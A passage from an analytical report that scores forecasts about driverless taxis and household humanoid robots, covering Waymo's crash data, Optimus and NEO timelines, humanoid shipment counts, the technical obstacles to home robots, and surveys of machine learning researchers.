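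Cruise's fines were small. It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, as Newsday reported, and $500,000 to settle the criminal charge. The Public Utilities Commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Losing its permits and its service did the company much more harm. Cruise later resumed testing in Arizona, but GM stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

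### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo's published comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and includes crashes regardless of fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
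|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

For serious injuries and deaths, the percentages imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, and it has been stable as the fleet has grown. Three months earlier, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% for serious or fatal injuries and 82% for any injury.

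Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The choice of human benchmark affects the results. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark also gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

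Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no one inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injuries, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone, and it doesn't publish a separate count of them, so its published rates don't show whether it would pass the test of 275 million miles without a death.

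### What caused the delay

People usually attribute the late arrival of driverless cars to unsolved technical problems, regulation, money or publicity. These causes overlap, since technology that takes longer to build also costs more, and a serious accident brings in regulators. But they have different implications for the original forecasts.

Unsolved technology best explains the misses between 2017 and 2021. Tesla could have kept a person in the driver's seat for its planned coast-to-coast drive, so it didn't need permission to run without one, but it still missed the date. Cruise had permits and billions of dollars, yet its software responded to a pedestrian under the car by pulling over. Waymo's safety record is evidence against this explanation, because it shows that the technology now works well on city streets in several places. But that record comes mostly from recent years, so it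 is weak evidence of what was possible in 2020. If technology was the main cause, the forecasts of capability were right that driverless cars were possible but wrong about when. Forecasts of a car that could drive itself anywhere were less accurate, because no company offers one yet.

Regulators can delay a service. In October 2023 the DMV ended Cruise's driverless operations in California in a day, and in 2026 the state barred Waymo from its freeways. But both decisions followed problems on the road, and the 2023 order applied only to Cruise. Regulators had been fairly permissive before Cruise's accident. The Public Utilities Commission had allowed driverless services to expand in San Francisco even though the city had asked for safety requirements first. If regulation had been the main obstacle, the forecasts of capability could have been right even though the service came late. But driverless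 cars should then have been ready for public use around 2020 and waiting for approval. Waymo's early service near Phoenix comes closest to this, but it was small, and the companies that missed their dates had no comparable service ready.

A shortage of money explains why driverless taxis spread slowly better than it explains why they started late. GM (2024) attributed its withdrawal to growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand the business, but it planned to keep working towards fully autonomous personal vehicles. Ford's partner Argo AI had closed two years earlier. But money was plentiful when companies made their forecasts, and GM's $10 billion did not produce a lasting service. A shortage of money could make a forecast of wide use wrong even if a forecast of capability was right. In these cases, though, investors seem to have withdrawn partly because the technology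 was taking longer than expected.

Some of the dates, such as Ford's, may have been publicity to attract investors and staff rather than serious forecasts. If so, missing them is better evidence of how companies advertise than of how well experts predict technology. However, companies also spent billions of dollars on these plans, and insiders such as Chris Urmson had similar personal hopes. Publicity probably made the dates earlier and more confident than they should have been, but many of the people involved seem to have believed that driverless cars were close.

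## Dates given for household and humanoid robots, and the outcomes

Forecasts about home robots are harder to score than forecasts about driverless taxis because people use "home robot" for machines that have little in common. The term covers both a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner and a two-legged machine that folds laundry while an employee in another building controls its arms.

### What counts as a general-purpose home robot

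A general-purpose home robot does many household tasks without human control, in homes that nobody has prepared for it. Most machines that people call home robots or humanoids fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Machine | Many different tasks | Ordinary homes | No person steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum or lawnmower | No | Yes | Yes |
| Home humanoid with a remote operator | Yes | Yes | No |
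| Humanoid in a factory | Usually a few set tasks | No | Often, under supervision |

"Humanoid" describes only a robot's shape, which is roughly that of a person, with two arms and usually two legs. A humanoid robot may be unable to do any housework.

The remote operator of a home robot wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot's movements, so the skill and judgement come from the person. This is much more involvement than Waymo's remote staff have when they advise its taxis.

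The condition about human steering should allow some exceptions. A robot that did nine chores in ten alone and called an operator for the tenth would fairly count as general-purpose, but one that needed an operator for most chores would not, however many it could finish.

### One American home in ten by 2020

In a December 2015 press release, *Robots to Reside in more than 1 in 10 American Households*, the British market research company Juniper Research forecast that more than one in ten American households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from fewer than one in 25 in 2015. Many readers would take "consumer robot" to mean a general-purpose home robot, and in that sense the forecast failed, because nobody was selling one in 2020.

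Juniper had expected "task-oriented" robots for chores such as mowing and vacuuming to dominate shipments, and gave the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a garden sprinkler as examples. It described more complex robots, such as SoftBank's humanoid Pepper, as heavily limited by the technology of the time.

The literal forecast was fairly modest. Going from 4% of households to 10% in five years takes growth of about 20% a year. The United States had roughly 127 million households in 2020, so about 13 million had to own a robot for the forecast to come true. By then iRobot, which makes the Roomba, had sold more than 30 million home robots worldwide, and about half of its sales were in the United States. That suggests iRobot alone had sold some 15 million robots in the country, not counting its competitors' sales, though some had worn out and some homes had bought two or three.

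Juniper's forecast therefore probably came true, though sales figures can't prove it. A household survey would be better evidence, because the forecast was about ownership. The forecast doesn't belong among the failures of robotics, but it isn't evidence that forecasters were right about robot servants either. Juniper was predicting the spread of a product already in shops, which is much easier than predicting when engineers will make a new kind of machine work.

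### A robot in every home

South Korea's government had a far more ambitious target. In 2006 its Ministry of Information and Communication was planning for a robot in every home, which press reports said would happen between 2015 and 2020. The early models were meant to pass on messages, teach children English and entertain them. Adoption was slower than planned, even counting robot vacuums, because the target was every household. Phones and smart speakers now do much of what the ministry wanted from robots, so it may have been right about part of the demand.

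Bill Gates's essay "A Robot in Every Home", which *Scientific American* published in January 2007, compared robotics with the personal computer business of the mid-1970s. Gates gave no date for robots in every home and wrote that nobody could say when, or even if, the industry would take off, so his expectation can't be scored as a failed forecast. The 2013 date in the essay is the year by which the Korean ministry hoped to reach its target, and it counts against the ministry rather than Gates.

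In 2015, Juniper's analyst Steffen Sorrell similarly compared robots to the personal computer of the late 1970s. About half of American homes had a computer by 2000. If robots followed the same course from 2015, they would reach half of homes in the late 2030s. Neither Gates nor Sorrell made this projection, but their comparison allows a much slower timetable than the titles suggest.

### The dates Musk gave for Optimus

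Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, later called Optimus, in August 2021 and said a prototype would probably be ready the next year. Tesla met that date by showing a prototype on stage in September 2022, but Musk has missed the dates he gave for the robot to do useful work and go on sale.

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2024, Musk said the company might be able to sell Optimus to outside customers by the end of 2025, but he called his dates guesses. In January 2025 he said he expected Tesla to build several thousand robots that year and was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of it. His guess for deliveries to other companies was now the second half of 2026.

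Tesla's output in 2026 shows how far the company was from the production forecast. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Tesla built only a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, building several thousand would have taken more than a year. Output rose to several hundred a week in August, but Tesla kept most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those that worked in its factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla does not plan to sell this version of the robot.

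In October 2026 Tesla announced that it had started producing Optimus robots on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It called them its first production-quality robots, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Musk moved the first deliveries to outside customers to around the end of 2027, as Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). He said that the hands, durability and AI all needed more work. The first of these customers will be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, so the first deliveries would not put robots in homes even if they arrived on time.

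The line is designed for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. ETV Bharat reports that Musk aimed to reach that rate by the end of 2027, while Lambert reports that he expected it to take at least a year and possibly longer. Tesla was more cautious in its written update, where it called the operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no figure, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). In early December Musk again said large-scale production would come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes. If Tesla was building 500 robots a week in August 2026, it would have to raise its output fortyfold in 16 months to meet the end-of-2027 target.

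Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Its production figures will therefore be a poor guide to how many robots do useful work, at least at first.

### NEO and its remote operators

NEO, from the company 1X, is closer to what people mean by a home robot. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first American deliveries for 2026.

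1X (2026) said in a statement on its new factory in Hayward, California, that it had sold its whole first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. "Sold" overstates this, because a customer could reserve a NEO with a refundable $200 deposit, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Ten thousand deposits come to $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer pays the full price. The orders show that thousands of people are interested in a home robot, but they don't yet show that those people will keep one.

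The factory was in full production by 30 April 2026. Its first robots went to 1X's laboratory and to internal tests in homes. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) still gave the end of 2026 for NEO's arrival in American homes. Buyers elsewhere must wait until 2027 at the earliest.

A single delivery to a paying customer by 31 December 2026 would meet the date for first shipments and show that customers can buy a home humanoid. Whether that humanoid is general-purpose depends on how much of its work the remote operators do.

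SlashGear reports that human operators controlled NEO for every task when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It also nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. A person in a headset controlled all of these movements, so slow hardware or slow remote control must explain at least part of the poor performance.

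1X wants autonomous work to be the normal mode. The first owners will get a robot that can do basic chores alone, and cooking will be blocked at first. For a chore that NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who guides the robot through it. The sequence is as follows:

1. The owner schedules the session and lets the employee in, by voice or by phone. The employee can't connect at will.
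2. Lights where the robot's ears would be change colour for as long as someone else is in control.
3. The employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. 1X promises to blur people, and the owner can mark rooms that the robot must not enter.
4. 1X uses the session to train NEO's AI model, so that the robot should need less help with a similar task next time.

SMARTmania points out that keeping the robot out of the bathroom for privacy prevents it from cleaning there on its own. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a headset from anywhere in the world, which would be useful but would not make it autonomous.

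Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, made a stronger forecast than the delivery date when he said that NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, although not very well at first. This is hard to reconcile with a robot that can do only basic chores on its own when it arrives, unless "most tasks" means most of what owners ask for on an ordinary day. A fair test would be the share of requested chores that NEO finishes without anyone controlling it. California already publishes a similar count of remote help for Waymo's taxis.

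1X has been open about its operators, but when Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event in October 2024, Musk did not mention on stage that people were partly controlling them. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that all in-person demonstrations of humanoids handling objects relied on remote operation. If he was right, such demonstrations were even weaker evidence of a coming product than the early drives of self-driving cars, in which the cars drove themselves.

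### Where the humanoids went in 2026

Makers shipped far more humanoids in 2026 than in any earlier year, but analysts disagree about how many. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three of the counts below, and 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) gives the IDC and Frost & Sullivan counts.

| Who counted | Humanoids, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
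|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | World |

The highest count is almost twice the lowest, possibly because the analysts define "humanoid" differently. The Chinese company Galbot, for example, ranks among the leading makers of humanoids, yet its S1 moves on wheels. Brooks expects people to use the word much more broadly, and to go on calling robots humanoids as they acquire wheels, simpler grippers and varying numbers of arms. A forecast of humanoid shipments could then come true because the word covers more machines than it used to.

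All the counts show rapid growth. Counterpoint found nearly 300% more shipments than in the first half of 2025, and IDC found 432% more. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its total for the year past 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The research company Omdia counted 13,000 for the whole of 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：2035年人形機器人 年出貨量增至260萬台*.

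Few of these robots do work that a person would otherwise be paid for. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026:

- entertainment and performances, together with research, education and data collection: more than 60%
- guiding visitors and helping in shops: about 19%
- manufacturing: 13%
- warehouses and logistics: 5%

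Those shares leave at most about 3% for all other uses combined, including housework. UBTech, a Chinese maker that sells mainly to car and electronics factories, has started a consumer brand, but its products are for companionship and educational entertainment rather than housework.

Growth in the third quarter came mostly from places such as theme parks and shops. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong parks in China by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse projects were still largely in trials, and Counterpoint expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. But Galbot's pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan had already moved from a pilot to daily commercial operation.

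A count of working robots would be much lower than a count of shipments. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) relays the estimate from Bloomberg. It comes from one executive, but it fits Counterpoint's figures on how customers use the robots.

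Agility Robotics shows how wide the gap between robots ordered and robots deployed can be. It makes humanoids for warehouses and factories and has a longer commercial record than most of its competitors. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. Agility listed nine committed facilities, but only one customer had confirmed a deployment, and its best-known customer had three robots. Agility also had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027, from a company it has other ties with. This works out at $300,000 a robot, or 15 times the price of a NEO.

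Robot makers' most extreme forecasts far exceed those of analysts. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Juniper forecast the same share for single-task robots by 2020. IDC, which is optimistic about the industry, predicts that makers will ship 750,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030. If shipments grow at a steady rate from about 55,000 in 2026 to that figure, they will total roughly 1.5 million over the five years. Even if each robot went to a different American home, they would reach little more than 1% of households.

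### Brooks's predictions about robots

In one of his 2018 predictions, Brooks said that an expensive robot able to get around almost any American home would become a product no earlier than 2030. NEO is expensive at $20,000, so his prediction would be wrong if NEO could get around almost any home by itself before then. Working in only some homes, or needing an operator to take it up the stairs, would not be enough.

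He gave two more dates that bear on housework. He expected a robot that could physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and using the toilet, no earlier than 2028. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would be by 2040. The prediction about hands is more informative because it also has a "by" date.

In March 2025 Brooks added a prediction that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" up to 1 January 2036. He also predicted that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people over that period unless engineers find new types of mechanical system.

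Both parts of Brooks's prediction are still open, and neither will be easy to score. He gives no measure of dexterity, and he allows that robot hands may improve markedly and still be pathetic compared with human hands. His prediction about safety makes an exception for new mechanical systems, so the result could be disputed if a maker changed its design. Thousands of NEOs walking around in homes by 2030 with few injuries would count strongly against him. But if 1X said that a light, soft robot had proved him wrong, Brooks could reply that it fell under the exception. He already notes that makers are turning to lighter robots, which are safer but too weak to support an elderly person.

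Brooks's group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics later delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He has published a slide from 1998 that makes much the same case for humanoids as today's companies do. His experience is a good reason to take his doubts about the schedule seriously, although he started early and so formed his expectations when progress was slow.

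### How the forecasts score

None of these forecasters gave a 10%, 50% or 90% date. Musk called some of his dates guesses, and the table lists those as medians. He spoke confidently about several thousand useful robots in 2025, so the table lists that date as a firm deadline.

| Forecast | Window | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2006: a robot in every home | 2015 to 2020 | Slow miss |
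| Juniper Research, 2015: a consumer robot in more than one in ten US homes | By the end of 2020 | Probably met, by single-task machines |
| Musk, August 2021: an Optimus prototype | In 2022 | Met |
| Musk, April 2024: Optimus on sale to outside customers | By the end of 2025, as a guess | Late against the median |
| Musk, January 2025: several thousand Optimus robots built and doing useful things | By the end of 2025 | Slow miss |
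| Musk, January 2025: Optimus deliveries to other companies | July to December 2026, as a guess | Open, almost certain to be late against the median |
| 1X, 2025: first NEO deliveries in the US | In 2026 | Open |
| Børnich, 1X: NEO does most tasks by itself | In 2026 | Open |
| Musk, October 2026: Optimus deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Open |
| Unnamed chief executive: humanoids in 10% of US homes | By 2030 | Open |
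| Brooks, 2018: an expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| Brooks, 2025: poor dexterity and unsafe walking humanoids | Until 1 January 2036 | Open |

More than half of the forecasts are still open, so the table can't yet show whether today's robot makers are too optimistic. The forecasts that have come due are mixed, and three of them are Musk's. Like his dates for self-driving cars, those three mostly reflect one person's view of one company.

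### Are the dates slipping by months or by decades?

The makers can argue that their recent dates are not comparable to South Korea's plan. The Korean window closed six years ago, and homes there are still nowhere near the target. By contrast, Musk's date for supplying other companies has slipped 12 to 18 months, from the second half of 2026 to around the end of 2027. As of summer 2026, 1X had kept its 2026 date. Both companies have working factories, which no maker of home humanoids had in 2006. Some targets have even risen. UBTech first expected to ship 2,000 to 3,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026 but later raised the figure to 5,000, and if it ships that many, its first forecast will have been too low.

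This is a good argument about hardware. Companies can now build humanoids in the thousands, and a 2015 forecast that this would take until 2040 would have been far too late.

The argument is weaker for useful work. Short delays can add up to a long one, as Musk's dates for outside sales of Optimus suggest. In April 2024 the date was 20 months away. In October 2026 it was about 14 months away, only six months closer after 30 months. At that pace, the remaining 14 months would take 70, and the first delivery would come in 2032. This is a crude calculation from two dates, and a project can speed up once its factory is running. But a similar extrapolation from Musk's self-driving dates gave 2021, which was too early.

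Some of the dates have also held because the companies promised less than it sounds. 1X can deliver NEO on time and have employees in headsets operate the robot remotely for difficult chores. Some people in the industry are openly cautious about this gap. In a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report quoted by Brooks, Kaan Dogrusoz, the chief executive of Weave Robotics, said that humanoids "are not yet well defined products" and compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

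The next two years should make it easier to tell the two kinds of delay apart. 1X plans to raise its capacity from 10,000 NEOs a year to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. It could have people remotely operate a few hundred robots, but if 100,000 owners each wanted an hour of help a day, it would need about 12,500 operators working eight-hour shifts every day. A $499 monthly subscription brings in about $16 a day, which would have to cover both the robot and that hour of labour.

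## Why a general-purpose home robot is hard to build

1X can avoid hiring thousands of remote operators only if NEO finishes nearly every chore by itself. That is hard because a chore has many small steps, and one mistake can ruin it.

### A chore of 50 steps

Suppose that clearing a table takes 50 steps, such as grasping a cup or opening the dishwasher, and that a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the chore, the robot finishes the chore about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951). Even then, a robot that does three such chores a day would fail about once a week.

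Robots can also retry, which makes the simple calculation too pessimistic. If a robot has a 90% chance of succeeding at a step on each attempt and can retry once after a failure, it completes the step 99% of the time. It would then finish the 50-step chore 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% without retries.

However, a retry helps only if the robot detects its mistake and can recover from it. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak describe their winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household chores. Their robot often closed its gripper on empty air and then got stuck because the training examples almost never showed a gripper reopening. A simple rule that reopened the gripper roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common.

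Some steps fail no matter how often the robot tries them. The chores that this robot never finished usually contained one step that needed very high precision, or a sequence slightly beyond the model's limits. A robot that does 49 steps perfectly but can't do the fiftieth averages 98% reliability per step, but it never finishes the chore.

### Grasping and touch

When Larchenko and colleagues labelled the failures in 15 of their 50 tasks, about a third came from clumsiness in picking up or releasing objects. Soft objects are harder to handle because they can take so many shapes. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted in Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, points out that a wooden block can rest on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. Holson nevertheless thinks robots can now learn to fold towels, because they need only to pinch and pull. An error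 of one to three centimetres does no harm in folding a towel, but buttoning a shirt requires much more precision.

People also rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations an object makes as it starts to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long to light it. The video shows only one person doing one task, but it suggests that touch makes such work faster and more reliable, even when the work is possible without it.

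Most industrial robots still grip with two parallel fingers or suction cups. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

### How robots learn chores

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. They trained it as follows:

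1. They started with a network that had already learned to connect images with text from the web.
2. They collected recordings of robots doing tasks, including about 400 hours from mobile robots in about 100 homes. Each recording pairs camera images and joint positions with the robot's movements.
3. They adjusted the network to make the recorded movements more probable. In symbols, training maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), where a is a short series of movements, o is the images and joint positions, and ℓ is the instruction.
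4. They added a smaller network that produces smooth movements. During training it receives recorded movements mixed with random noise and learns to remove the noise. In use it starts from pure noise and reaches a usable movement in ten rounds.

When someone asks the finished robot to clean a kitchen, its model first chooses a smaller task, such as picking up a plate, and then sends commands to the arms and wheels 50 times a second. The model receives no touch or force signals.

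The main shortage is recordings of robots attempting tasks. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train one large language model with the million or so episodes in the largest robot datasets. An episode records one attempt at a task and can contain thousands of images, so the ratio exaggerates the gap. But people had already written the text for other reasons, whereas someone usually has to operate a robot to record an episode. Simulation is cheaper, but it often doesn't capture the complexity of real rooms. Black and colleagues worked around the shortage by using other kinds of data, and 97.6% of the examples in their first phase of training did not come from mobile robots doing housework.

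Differences between homes make the shortage worse. A taxi company can use one map of a city for thousands of cars, but each home is a new place that usually gets only one robot. To measure this problem, Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not among those locations. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one that had trained in the test rooms. For simple tidying, then, data from about 100 homes may be enough to remove most of the disadvantage of working in a new one. The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open.

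### Results in unfamiliar homes and in simulation

The same researchers also tested their robots in three real homes that had not supplied training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task in each home. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently. However, they gave credit for partial progress, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%, and the scores don't show how often the robots finished a chore. They also didn't compare the robots' speed with that of people.

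Robots also struggle with unfamiliar objects. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four models on objects that were not in their training data, placed in random positions, with 50 trials per task. The best model, a predecessor of π0.5, succeeded 81% of the time at cleaning a dish, 73% at putting a sponge in a pot and 37% at unzipping a bag. None of the other three exceeded 13% on any of these tasks. These figures are approximate, since 81% of 50 trials is not a whole number.

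The BEHAVIOR Challenge has far more trials and counts completed chores, but it is an easier test of generalisation because the robot trains on the same chores and only the starting positions are new. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes a 2026 entry by Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), and *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a higher score.

| Entry | Chores | Trials | Chores fully completed | Who ran the test |
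|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2025 winner | 50 | 500 | 12.4% | Organisers, on hidden cases |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 | 100 | 1,000 | 27.3% | The team, on public cases |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | 100 | 1,000 | 45.4% | The team, on public cases |

The best public result among the top five teams of 2025 was 14.4%, so the success rate roughly tripled in a year, even though the new contest had more chores and a shorter time limit. If every chore had 50 equally hard, independent steps, reliability per step would have risen from 96.2% to 98.4%. Finishing 95% of chores would still require cutting the error rate per step by a factor of about 15.

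The 2026 time limit was 1.5 times the average time people took when they steered the same simulated robot. Steering it is difficult, so a person would probably do the chore much faster by hand.

A general-purpose AI model did surprisingly well as a robot controller. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, practise individual chores in simulation and write notes for later attempts. On 14 chores it scored 0.639, counting partial progress, compared with 0.108 for their vision-language-action model. The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose chores on which the other model was weak and Astra had usually done better in trials. In a separate check on new layouts, Astra succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts. It was also about 17 times slower than real time, and a typical attempt took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra computed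 its next move, whereas events in a real home would continue.

### Safety near people

Even a competent robot has to be safe around children and elderly people. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot may fall over if its power goes off. Engineers haven't solved this problem yet. Brooks thinks they may, as his own company did for robot arms that could drop on someone.

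Larger robots are more dangerous when they fall. If every dimension of a robot doubles, its weight rises eightfold, and Brooks estimates that the energy its motors need to keep it balanced does too. In a fall, that energy can swing a metal leg into a bystander. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which would be impractical in most kitchens.

Wheels reduce the danger of falling but don't remove it. The simulated robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge has a wheeled base, yet it fell during long drives under Astra's control, so Larchenko and colleagues limited its speed to 0.2 metres a second, about a seventh of normal walking speed.

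### Moravec's observation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers more easily than a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, since animals developed sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing and grasping easy because their brains do the difficult computation without conscious effort.

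Moravec's observation explains why success at games or writing was a poor guide to when robots would do housework. The South Korean government could have known about this difficulty when it planned to put a robot in every home by 2020, since Moravec had published his warning 18 years before the plan.

How long ago a skill evolved doesn't explain the whole delay. People also find it easy to recognise speech and objects, yet computers learned to do both once engineers had enough examples and computing power. The shortage of suitable data therefore seems to explain more. Planning, which should be the easier part for a machine, causes failures too. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models plan long household tasks. Even the best met only 59% of the goals and completed 16% of the tasks. The tests used GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL models, and newer ones may plan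 better.

### Touch or more data

Brooks thinks many humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. Figure plans to teach its humanoids from everyday video of people, and Tesla has workers record chores with cameras on helmets and backpacks. Such video records where a hand goes, but not how hard it presses or whether an object is slipping. Brooks points out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all built on established ways to record sound, pictures and words. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

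Those who expect more data and larger models to suffice can point to the history of language models. Many researchers believed that a machine could not master language without experience of the things that words describe, but models trained on text alone got much further than those researchers expected. A robot might likewise learn to infer force from the way objects bend and move in video. Larchenko and colleagues' score on the 50 chores from 2025 has already risen from 0.260 to 0.371, and they attribute part of this progress to longer training.

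Astra's result also supports this side, because Astra had no contact or force signals and used images and finger positions to judge whether a grasp held. But the simulator gave it distances accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre, far more accurate than a real depth camera's. The result shows that a robot can do some chores without touch when its vision is nearly perfect.

A reader of Brooks's essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and find the right object by feel. This is a good answer to companies that promise robots able to do all human manual work, but a weaker argument against a robot that only tidies and loads the dishwasher. Brooks told another reader that he was ruling out only the idea that ordinary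 cameras would be enough, not other kinds of sensor.

A fair test would compare two versions of the same robot, one with touch and force sensors and one with only cameras, after equal amounts of training. Both would work without remote operators in 100 unfamiliar homes, on chores that include buttoning a shirt and finding keys in a full bag. If the camera-only robot finished 95% of the chores at close to human speed, Brooks would be wrong. If it stopped improving at those two chores despite ten times more video, while the robot with touch kept getting better, the result would strongly support him.

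Brooks's timetable is easier to test than his argument about touch. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Such a deployment before September 2035 would prove the timetable wrong, but his argument about touch could still be right if the robots had touch sensors.

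## Physical tasks in surveys of machine learning researchers

Most of the robot forecasts so far came from companies or from Brooks. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked large numbers of machine learning researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks, including a few that need a robot. Most of these researchers had no robot to sell. Of those who answered in 2016, 82% worked in academia, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

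The writer Scott Alexander credits the 2016 respondents in *Through a Glass Darkly* with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did. But that revolution has mostly involved text, images and code, so the praise may not apply to their forecasts for physical tasks.

### The four surveys

| When researchers answered | Where they had published | Responses | Year with a 50% chance of human-level machines |
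|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | The same six | 2,052 | 2042 |

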